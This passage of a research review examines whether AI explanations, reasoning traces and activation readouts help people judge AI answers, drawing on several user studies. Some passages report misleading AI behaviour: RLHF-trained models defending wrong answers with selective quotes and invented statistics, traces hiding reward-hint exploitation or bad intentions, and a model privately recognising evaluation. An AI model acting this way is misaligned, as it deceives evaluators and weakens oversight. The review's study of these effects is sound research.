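The newest models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces are substantially less useful for monitoring than those of earlier models, and that the model can complete many more tasks without a trace. It is also better at controlling what its trace contains, though this doesn't mean it hides its reasoning. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, but that its traces are still readable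 and informative. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its evaluations, but less of it in its more powerful models.

The three companies use different tests, and none publishes a full set of faithfulness results, so their models are hard to compare. Most of the tests are meant to catch misconduct by AI agents, not to help someone judge a medical answer. But if a model does more of its work without writing it down, even an accurate summary of its trace will cover less of what led to the answer.

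### Explanations that a reader can check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that faithfulness matters less than people assume when someone has a single decision to make. In their view, an explanation helps only if it makes the answer easier to verify.

Their main example is a maze. An AI answers "yes" when asked whether a route leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the route, she can trace it, and if it never crosses a wall, the answer is right, however the AI found it. If the route does cross a wall, the answer could still be right, because there may be another route.

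A diagnosis is different. The woman with the headache can check whether her blind spot faded within an hour, and if it didn't, she has found a fault in the explanation. But even if it did, she would need medical knowledge, an examination or perhaps a scan to tell whether a more dangerous condition could cause the same symptoms.

The difference can be expressed as a cost. Suppose that solving a problem alone takes S minutes, checking an explanation takes V minutes, and the AI is right with probability p. If the check always reveals whether the answer is right, and the person solves the problem herself whenever it is wrong, she spends on average

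V + (1 − p)S

minutes. Checking saves time only if V is less than pS. For a maze that takes five minutes to solve and half a minute to check, with an AI that is right 80% of the time, the average falls from 5 minutes to 1.5. If checking a diagnosis requires the same examination as making one, V is about as large as S and the explanation saves nothing.

Explanations can also help by exposing a bad mistake. If a heat map for a lung cancer diagnosis highlights something outside the lung, a doctor should be suspicious. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom improves decisions. The model may be wrong for a plausible reason, as when it classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, although the reviewer concluded that the film was terrible. Or it may be right for a bad reason, and the person then rejects a correct answer. Even a person who avoids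 that mistake still has to solve the problem herself.

Fok and Weld tested the argument against 29 results from earlier experiments, checking whether people with AI advice did better than both people alone and the AI alone. The combination did better in all five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people did just as well with the AI's answer and a confidence score as with an explanation. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, and someone else might have classified them differently. For example, they counted written reasons as checkable for some trivia questions but not for a set of logic problems. Outperforming both the person and the AI is also a demanding standard, and an explanation could improve a reader's judgement without meeting it.

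How easily people can check an explanation also depends on the question. If the maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest, a route to one exit proves little, and Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to each. Similarly, an argument for migraine doesn't show how well the symptoms fit other conditions. The reader's knowledge matters too, since most people know that a route can't pass through a wall but few know which symptoms rule out a bleed in the brain.

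An explanation can be faithful to how a model reached its answer without helping anyone check that answer, and the reverse is also possible. If a hospital published every numerical weight in a simple statistical model that predicts the risk of infection, the explanation would be perfectly faithful, but no patient could use thousands of weights to check her own result. Conversely, a chatbot asked whether 391 is a prime number might answer "no" only because similar text appeared in its training data, then add that 17 × 23 = 391. This explanation is unfaithful because the multiplication played no part in producing the answer, but it is a valid proof that anyone with a calculator can check.

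### Training on human approval

Training a language model on human ratings can reward answers that only look right. Developers usually train a second model to predict the ratings, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) by having people judge a model's answers from before and after the training. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could see the passage, the model's choice and its argument. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers tried two sources of reward when training the model for the reading task. For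 programming, they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, to imitate how the students checked code.

| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' errors, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, people's judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
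| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, so the training mainly made wrong answers more convincing. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which was easy to notice. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and it supported wrong answers with selective quotations or invented statistics. The wrong programs became harder to read and more often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent at least as much time on the answers given after training, so lack of effort does not explain their additional errors.

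With enough time, the readers could have checked every argument against the passage, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far too much to read carefully in three minutes. A time limit may therefore prevent people from checking an explanation even when they have the source text.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often, so the problem was the reward rather than further training itself. The experiment used small models with 7 billion parameters, and developers have since made more use of rewards that a program can check. The percentages therefore do not show how often current models mislead people.

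Later studies have found related effects in reasoning traces. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues trained models that could earn rewards by exploiting hints, the traces mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Davies and Bearman cite evidence that penalising a model for writing about bad intentions can teach it to hide them without changing its behaviour. These findings do not show how often people accept wrong answers, so they do not update Wen and colleagues' figures, but they suggest that rewarding correct results is not enough to make explanations honest.

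### Translating internal activity into text

If models' own explanations are unreliable, researchers can try to read their internal activity directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models for this purpose. The first receives a list of numbers from inside the model under study and describes it in English. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. If h is the original list, V the first model and R the second, training tries to minimise

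‖h − R(V(h))‖²

which is the squared distance between the original numbers and the reconstructed ones.

In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but didn't write this in its output. The researchers confirmed these findings by other methods, which is necessary because the training rewards good reconstruction rather than true descriptions.

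Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description of a model's internal activity can contain enough information to reconstruct that activity while being wrong about what it does. Similarly, "the man drinking champagne" can direct someone to the right guest at a party even if his glass contains sparkling water. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which descriptions of internal activity picked out the right activity from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. The researcher who ran it took this as evidence that the reconstruction worked, not that the descriptions were good.

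In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that longer training made the descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour, but also led them to include more details that the context did not support. Chen's alternative training method slowed this increase in unsupported details. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), broad themes are more often right than specific claims, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that appear once. A researcher can compare many descriptions and discard the outliers, but a patient who saw only one would not know which details to ignore.

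Other ways of reading internal activity have limits too. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. It did no better than chance on the model that had become misleading through approval training.

Anthropic's interpretability team has nevertheless made such tools a priority. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's shift from seeking a complete account of how neural networks work to doing research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect internal activity directly. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic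 Vision for Interpretability*.

These tools are for developers who investigate a model's behaviour. Even with a perfect translation, the woman with the headache would learn only that the model had, for example, linked her symptoms to migraine. She would still need medical knowledge to judge whether the link was correct.

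## Explanations shown to people without the specialist knowledge

Laypeople have to judge an explanation using what they already know. Before chatbots were common, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

In later experiments with language models, explanations helped people a lot on logic questions, perhaps a little on hard science problems, and not measurably on visual puzzles. Explanations take more work to check on some of these tasks than on others, which may partly explain the differences.

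### Science problems beyond the reader's ability

Palod and colleagues wanted participants who knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to check the answer. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, a group of highly selective universities. DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants said whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

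The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer only
- the answer with a justification, for which a second model, DeepSeek V3, had instructions to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong
- the answer with DeepSeek R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of that trace, which GPT-4o mini wrote in under 250 words
- the answer with a for-and-against explanation, in which DeepSeek V3 gave reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong

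The next table shows the share of answers that participants accepted, and the discrimination (d') and response bias (c) calculated from those shares. A more negative c means a stronger tendency to accept.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
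| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| For-and-against explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

People who saw the trace could tell right answers from wrong ones about as well (d' = 0.57) as people who saw the for-and-against explanation (d' = 0.54), and both groups judged about 60% of the answers correctly. These figures do not support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the for-and-against explanation improved this ability, while traces and justifications merely persuaded people.

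False trust was highest when participants saw the answer alone and lower with every kind of explanation. This contradicts Palod and colleagues' statement that traces and justifications significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. In a footnote, they acknowledge the high false trust without explanations and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge.

The two best formats did differ in how readily people accepted answers. Compared with the answer alone, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. The for-and-against explanation raised acceptance of right answers by seven points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by seven.

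Whether the trace or the for-and-against explanation is better depends on the model's error rate. If people kept the same acceptance rates with a model that was right 95% of the time, they would judge 74% of answers correctly with the trace and 67% with the for-and-against explanation. False trust would be about 3.6% with either. The for-and-against explanation has a clearer advantage when the model is often wrong and accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

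### What 25 people per group can show

All these comparisons rest on small samples. Each group made about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. With 100 judgements, a percentage near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, and the difference between two such percentages has a standard error of about 7 points. Two groups therefore need to differ by about 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

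The differences for wrong answers fall short of that. Acceptance was 7 points lower with the for-and-against explanation than with the answer alone, and 11 points lower than with the justification. For right answers, acceptance was 15 points higher with the trace than with the answer alone, and 14 points higher with the justification. These are the only two comparisons with the answer alone that pass the test. They pass narrowly, because the margin is slightly smaller for percentages around 75%, and would probably fail after a correction for the number of comparisons. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each person judged eight answers and judgements by the same person tend to be similar.

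The standard error of d' is about 0.18 in each group and 0.26 for the difference between two groups, so a difference would have to be about 0.5 to be reliable. The largest gap in the table, between the trace and the answer alone, is 0.42. The study therefore can't establish that any format improved discrimination over the answer alone, or rank the trace against the for-and-against explanation.

A larger study could settle some of this. It would need about 80 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a d' difference of 0.4, and about 180 per group to have the same chance of detecting the seven-point drop in accepted wrong answers. Both estimates treat the judgements as independent, so the real numbers would be higher.

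### Familiarity with the problem

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might be able to work it out with more time, or could not solve the problem. Each cell below gives the share of answers they judged correctly, followed by false trust.

| What participants saw | "I know the answer" | "I might be able to solve it" | "I cannot solve this" |
|---|---|---|---|
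| Answer only | 80.0% / 29.2% | 47.4% / 51.0% | 46.7% / 54.3% |
| Justification | 76.9% / 33.3% | 61.0% / 37.3% | 51.2% / 53.6% |
| Reasoning summary | 79.2% / 21.4% | 51.8% / 44.9% | 57.0% / 48.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% / 33.3% | 61.7% / 41.3% | 58.9% / 43.9% |
| For-and-against explanation | 61.5% / 28.6% | 64.0% / 35.7% | 56.7% / 45.9% |

The people in the last column, who could not solve the problem, are closest to the position of the woman with the headache. With the answer alone, they did no better than chance. A justification barely helped them, and more than half of the answers they accepted were wrong. Justifications seemed more useful to people who thought they might solve the problem, perhaps because they knew enough to follow the argument and notice a bad step.

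Palod and colleagues recommend for-and-against explanations for people who are unsure whether they can solve a problem. The middle column fits that advice, but among people who could not solve the problem, those shown the trace had the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust. That gap is only about two points, and if about half of each group's judgements belong in the last column, differences of less than 14 points could easily be chance. The first column is even less certain, because some of its percentages could come from as few as 11 judgements.

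If the trace did help people who couldn't do the mathematics, they may have noticed signs of trouble that they could understand without it. In an example from the study, DeepSeek R1 stops partway through solving an integral to check whether a rule always holds, then derives the rule again. A model might do this more often when a problem is hard for it. It might also weigh several answers, which was associated with more errors on Fedorova and colleagues' computer-security questions. This explanation is speculative because Palod and colleagues did not test what people had noticed.

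A for-and-against explanation gives other clues, and some of them are misleading. For the same integral, which DeepSeek R1 had solved correctly, the argument against the answer lists mistakes that someone could have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half. A reader who doesn't know calculus can't tell that the solution contains none of these mistakes, so she sees only reasons to doubt it. The format can improve her judgement only if the case against a wrong answer tends to sound more damaging than the case against a right one, which could happen if DeepSeek V3 sometimes finds the real mistake.

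Participants' ratings were a poor guide to which format worked best. In 83% of cases, they said the justification had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. The figure was 72% for the for-and-against explanation, 64% for the summary and 57% for the trace, which was the only text that DeepSeek R1 wrote while working towards its answer.

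### Visual puzzles

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations in three studies, two with visual puzzles and one with logic questions. The puzzles were RAVEN matrices, in which a grid of shapes follows hidden rules and the solver picks the missing panel from eight options.

In the first study, 27 people solved up to 16 puzzles in three stages. They answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map from DCNet, a model built for such puzzles.

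| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any AI help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. The explanation may not be the only cause of the rise in confidence, because people always saw it last. Some of them could have become more confident from considering the puzzle a third time, and the study had no group that did so without an explanation.

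Participants also knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. If it had kept up that record, they would have scored far higher than 50% by adopting all of its answers. They therefore lost accuracy mostly by rejecting right answers, and the explanations did not help with this.

In the second study, 100 people in five groups of 20 attempted ten puzzles each. One group worked alone and got 24.6% right. The other four saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heat map, or a probability for each of the eight options. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles. These four groups got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, with no reliable differences between them.

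Cohen and colleagues also measured error recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people replaced with the right one. This is stricter than measuring how often people rejected a wrong answer, because some then chose another wrong option. People who saw written explanations corrected 16.2% of the errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. The difference between the groups was just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold (p = 0.055).

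Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret, because the groups saw answers from different models. The written explanations came with answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the heat maps and probabilities came with answers from DCNet, and the group that saw only answers got half from each model. The researchers also chose the puzzles separately for each group so that the AI was right 60% of the time. Claude's mistakes may have been harder to correct than DCNet's.

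### Taking the decision away from the reader

Cohen and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if a rule had made some of the decisions for the 20 people who had seen probabilities. Under this rule, called "selective automation", a program accepts the AI's answer when its probability is more than 10 percentage points above that of the next option, and otherwise keeps the person's answer.

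| Puzzles with probabilities | Right AI answers adopted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide every time | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Selective automation | 95.0% | 31.2% | 69.5% |

The nine-point gain came from people adopting more of the AI's right answers, which added 11.5 points. They also corrected fewer of its wrong answers, which subtracted 2.5 points. The rule helped by stopping people from overruling the AI when the probabilities clearly favoured one option, not by making anyone better at spotting errors. It left people to decide the puzzles where the AI's answer was less certain.

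The researchers set the 10-point threshold before they looked at participants' performance, which makes the result more credible. But no one used the system, and a real user might work less carefully on the remaining puzzles, or more carefully because there were fewer of them. The rule also needs informative probabilities. DCNet's were useful even though nobody had calibrated them, since the rule used only the gap between the top two options. The same rule could do harm in a field where the model gives high probabilities to wrong answers.

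### Logic questions

In the third study, 80 people in groups of 20 answered ten questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. These questions present a short argument and ask, for example, which option would weaken it. They require careful reading but no knowledge of the law. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and the researchers again fixed its accuracy at 60%.

| What participants saw with the AI's answer | Right AI answers adopted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Final accuracy |
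|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation written by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation written by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations adopted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to exceed the AI's accuracy of 60%. The improvement is large enough to be convincing even with 20 people in each group, unlike the effects in the science study.

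The evidence on error recovery is weaker. People who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations corrected 38 of 80 wrong answers, compared with 22 for people who saw only the answer. The expert group corrected 29, and the gap between 38 and 29 could be due to chance. The paper also gives identical test statistics for accuracy and error recovery, which is probably a copying mistake. Even with the best explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

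The expert and ChatGPT-5 explanations had different purposes, so comparing them does not show that ChatGPT-5 explains logic better than experts do. Cohen and colleagues took the expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues, who had condensed those for the correct options from a commercial study guide. The guide did not explain the incorrect options, so Bansal and colleagues wrote a supporting argument for each of them in the same style. When the AI was wrong, participants in the expert group therefore read an argument that a person had written for the wrong answer.

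ChatGPT-5's instructions were more neutral. They asked for one or two sentences on each of the four options, describing the option's content and how it related to the argument. Cohen and colleagues showed the explanations unedited, so participants could probably compare the reasons for and against several options instead of reading only a defence of the AI's choice. Being able to compare options may have mattered more than who wrote the explanations. A study that gave experts the same instructions could separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the writer.

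Probabilities did not help on these questions. ChatGPT-5 had stated them as text and, according to an earlier version of the paper, often gave its chosen answer a very high probability whether or not the answer was right.

That earlier version described the results as a "persuasion paradox", in which explanations increase people's confidence and reliance but don't improve their decisions, and sometimes make those decisions worse. In the revised version, Cohen and colleagues use a more cautious title and say that the effect of explanations depends on the task. They also state that the differences between kinds of help on the puzzles were not statistically significant, and they treat selective automation only as a benchmark. The change was justified, because the results on the logic questions contradict any general claim that explanations persuade without helping.

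### Could the reader check the steps?

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help when they make an answer easier to verify, and much of this evidence fits that argument. On the logic questions, participants could see the whole argument and all the options on the screen, in ordinary language. If they were told that an option was irrelevant because the argument concerned cost and not safety, they could reread the argument to check.

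Readers can also check a puzzle explanation in principle, since all the shapes are visible, but this may take nearly as long as solving the puzzle. They have to compare a sentence such as "the number of triangles rises by one in each row" with every panel, and several rules can apply at once. Cohen and colleagues suggested in the earlier version of their paper that turning sentences into mental images strains readers' working memory, whereas logic questions are already in words, but they did not measure this strain.

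The science problems required knowledge as well as effort. A participant who had never learned integration by parts could not check a step that used it, however long she looked. Palod and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since the one-sided justification hardly helped people who said they could not solve the problem.

The comparison is limited because the studies used different models, scoring methods and kinds of participants. Even within Cohen and colleagues' work, the error-recovery rates are not directly comparable, because someone who rejects a wrong answer and guesses has a one-in-three chance of being right on a logic question but a one-in-seven chance on a puzzle.

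Readers who can already solve a problem have less to gain from an explanation. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) showed answers to competition mathematics problems, some with a justification and some without, to 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and reading. The students correctly judged 83.6% of the answers without a justification and 80.9% of those with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

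Justifications also helped language models judge the same answers. When the models had to respond at once, they were right 55% of the time without a justification and about 85% of the time with one. When they could reason first, they reached 85% without one. The justification seems to have saved them the work of solving the problem. It might similarly help a person who can follow a solution but couldn't have found it, though a model's behaviour is only weak evidence about people.

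### Clear steps that people still don't check

An explanation that a reader could check helps only if she checks it properly. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) tested a layout meant to make checking easier. It divided the solution to a school arithmetic problem into steps, each with its own goal, assumptions and result. Readers could click on a step to see which earlier steps it depended on.

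The analysis covered 80 people, who each judged four solutions from Llama 3.3, two of which were wrong. One group saw the new layout and the other saw an ordinary step-by-step solution.

| | New layout | Ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| People who never caught a mistake | 24 of 37 | 19 of 43 |

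People rated the new layout as easier and more useful but were no better at judging the solutions. They did slightly worse, and more of them never caught a mistake, but both differences could be due to chance. Almost any adult can check school arithmetic, so lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason for their errors.

Length is a more likely reason. The model made every step complete in itself by repeating information that an ordinary solution leaves out, which made its responses about three times as long. Each step may have been easier to check, but people had much more to read. The study compared two ways of presenting steps and had no group that saw only the answer, so it can't show whether steps help at all.

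Better models may also make the remaining errors harder to find. Zhu and colleagues compared seven models on mathematics and factual questions, using language models as judges. Their measure of usefulness gave equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to answers the judges had assessed correctly and incorrectly without a justification. On this measure, justifications from more accurate models tended to be less useful, mainly because the judges missed more of the wrong answers.

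Preference training had a similar effect in one small model, Tulu 3.1. The judges had accepted some wrong arithmetic answers when they saw no justification. They caught 72% of these errors when shown justifications from the model before preference training, and 60% when shown justifications from the model after it. This agrees with Wen and colleagues' finding that training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing, although the judges here were not people.

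Changing the style of a justification, or adding wording that matched the model's confidence, did not reliably help the judges, but two other methods did. For mathematics, a model compared its solution with several other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the justification to mention inconsistencies. For factual questions, the rewrite used the results of an outside fact-check. Unlike rewording alone, both methods added information that the original justification lacked.

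### Well-written explanations that add no information

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations that score highly for quality also improve decisions. The readers in all five experiments were language models, so the results can only suggest how people might respond.

The researchers used a program that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. A standard method called SHAP calculated how much each input, such as the previous week's use, raised or lowered the forecast. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned those numbers into short explanations for non-experts. Explanations of this kind had scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 in an earlier study, on automated ratings of qualities such as plausibility and coherence. The same two models then acted as readers and made 2,730 judgements about the forecasts.

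| Reader's task | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Predict how the forecast changes when an input changes | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five past examples, with or without explanations | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise that a forecast from normal data is reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
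| Recognise that a forecast from corrupted data is unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first three rows was statistically reliable. With only 60 weeks of data, though, the experiments could have missed a modest benefit.

Another experiment repeated the first task with a placebo, an explanation that belonged to a different week. Readers were right 45.0% of the time with no explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with the placebo. Their average confidence was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 out of 5, respectively. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence regardless of its content. But the evidence that the placebo raised confidence is borderline (p = 0.051), and in the first experiment even real explanations did not reliably make readers more confident than the same numbers alone did.

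The last two rows of the table cover forecasts based on false data. The researchers altered the past consumption figures so that winter weeks looked unusually low and summer weeks unusually high, then generated forecasts and explanations from them. Explanations halved the share of these bad forecasts that readers caught.

In signal detection terms, however, explanations hardly changed readers' ability to tell good forecasts from bad ones, but made them more willing to call any forecast reliable. Readers accepted 95.0% of the good forecasts and 70% of the bad ones without an explanation, and 98.3% and 85% with one. Their sensitivity (d') was 1.12 without an explanation and 1.09 with one, while their response criterion (c) fell from −1.08 to −1.58. Accepting more forecasts is still dangerous if the bad ones do serious harm, but the remedy would be to make readers more cautious as well as to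 improve the explanations.

The explanations correctly described which inputs had raised or lowered the program's forecast, but the inputs themselves were faulty. Readers already had the numbers behind each explanation, so the prose gave them nothing new to check. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning before the explanation when the data look unlike any the program has processed before, but they did not test one.

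## How professional knowledge changes the effect

A doctor can compare an explanation of a diagnosis with what she knows about the disease, which a patient usually can't do. Professionals should therefore gain more from explanations than laypeople do, and accept fewer wrong answers. Two medical experiments published in 2026 had seemingly conflicting results on this. Physicians diagnosing skin conditions improved least when the AI's prediction came with a written explanation, while radiologists improved most when it came with step-by-step reasoning.

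### The skin-diagnosis experiment

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had laypeople, primary care physicians and medical students diagnose skin conditions from photographs. The figures below come from this preprint; *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title. Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, summarizes the published article in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The summary reports matching results for laypeople, who gained about 13 points when the AI was right and lost about 21 when it was wrong.

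The 623 laypeople each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Half of the photographs in the pool showed melanomas. Participants first learned the standard warning signs, such as an asymmetrical shape or an irregular border, and practised on two examples. An image classifier supplied the predictions, which were right for 10 of each person's 12 photographs, close to the classifier's normal accuracy.

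Each participant saw one of four displays:

- the prediction with a confidence score (the basic display)
- a heat map of the areas that contributed to the prediction
- three similar images with the same diagnosis as the prediction
- a written explanation of the prediction

GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, wrote the explanations after the classifier had chosen the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4V the diagnosis and told it to list the reasons for it in short bullet points, including only criteria it was certain of. They gave it no option to reject the diagnosis, so when the classifier was wrong, GPT-4V argued for the wrong diagnosis. They acknowledge that these instructions may have made the explanations sound more confident.

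The researchers also varied when participants saw the prediction. Some answered alone, then saw it and could change their answer, while the others saw it from the start. Only the first group gave unaided answers, so the gains and losses below apply to that group.

### Laypeople followed right and wrong explanations

The table shows how many percentage points laypeople's accuracy rose or fell once they had seen the AI's prediction.

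| What laypeople saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic display | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

There were only two possible answers, so both columns measure agreement with the AI. A gain when the AI was right and a loss when it was wrong both mean that people agreed with it more often. Written explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong predictions, and by more than the basic display did.

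The gap between gain and loss was 34.5 points with written explanations and 23.2 with the basic display, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.032). However, neither the additional gain from right explanations nor the additional loss from wrong ones is statistically reliable on its own.

Written explanations still produced the largest overall gain, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If p is the share of predictions that are right, the average change in accuracy with written explanations is

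13.4p − 21.1(1 − p)

This is positive when p is above 61%. Written explanations do better than the basic display when p is above about 58%. If people reacted to each prediction as they did in the experiment, and the classifier was right 95% of the time, written explanations would raise accuracy by 11.7 points and the basic display would raise it by 7.4. A developer who tested only average accuracy would therefore choose the written explanation, although it makes each AI mistake more harmful.

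The average also gives equal weight to false alarms and missed melanomas, although missing a melanoma is much worse. Nearly all of the improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points across the four displays. Accuracy on melanomas rose by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

Participants could check part of each explanation against the photograph. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V's explanations rarely invented features but often cited warning signs that the photograph only partly showed. In one case, the classifier misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited the different shapes of the mole's two halves. A layperson could see that the mole was lopsided, but to reject the diagnosis she would have had to know how lopsided a harmless mole can be.

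The quality of the written explanations seems to have mattered little. Three dermatologists rated the heat maps, similar images and written explanations for correctness and informativeness, with only moderate agreement. When the AI was right and the explanation was poor, written explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 12 points more than heat maps did and about 9 points more than similar images did. When the explanation was good, text had no clear advantage. Zewe's MIT article about the published study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

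### Whether physicians resisted wrong advice

The 153 physicians had a much harder task. For each of 12 photographs, they entered up to three diagnoses in a text box that suggested names from a list of 445 conditions. Most of the photographs showed one of four diseases, including Lyme disease and atopic dermatitis, a common kind of eczema. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

Physicians working alone listed the right diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases and included it among their three diagnoses in 16.1%. The next table shows how many percentage points they gained with each display.

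| What physicians saw | Gain, first diagnosis right | Gain, right diagnosis among three |
|---|---|---|
| Basic display | 25.8 | 45.0 |
| Heat map | 21.6 | 48.8 |
| Similar images | 21.0 | 43.8 |
| Written explanation | 17.7 | 36.9 |

Zewe reports that clinicians performed best when they saw only the model's prediction, and that they caught its errors. The data do not establish the first claim. Clinicians performed 8.1 points worse with the written explanation than with the basic display, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better. The basic display also showed a confidence score, so clinicians did not see the prediction alone.

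The claim about catching errors rests on the finding that wrong predictions hardly changed physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. But physicians were right only 11.5% of the time on their own, so even if they had adopted every wrong prediction, their accuracy could have fallen by only about 11.5 points, or less if the AI's mistakes were on harder photographs. Laypeople were right 69.7% of the time on their own, so their accuracy could have fallen much more.

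A physician might mistake Lyme disease for eczema, see the AI's wrong prediction of psoriasis, and change her answer to psoriasis. She would have followed the AI, but her accuracy on that case would be zero both before and after. To measure resistance to wrong predictions, the researchers would need to count how often physicians switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis. They had the typed diagnoses needed for this count, but they based their claim on accuracy. Each physician also saw only two or three wrong predictions.

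The physicians often didn't follow the AI's advice when it was right. With its help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, while the AI was right about 79% of the time. So when the AI was right, they put its diagnosis first in no more than about 42% of cases and included it among their three diagnoses in no more than about 75%. People who reject that much correct advice will also reject some wrong advice, even if they can't tell the two apart.

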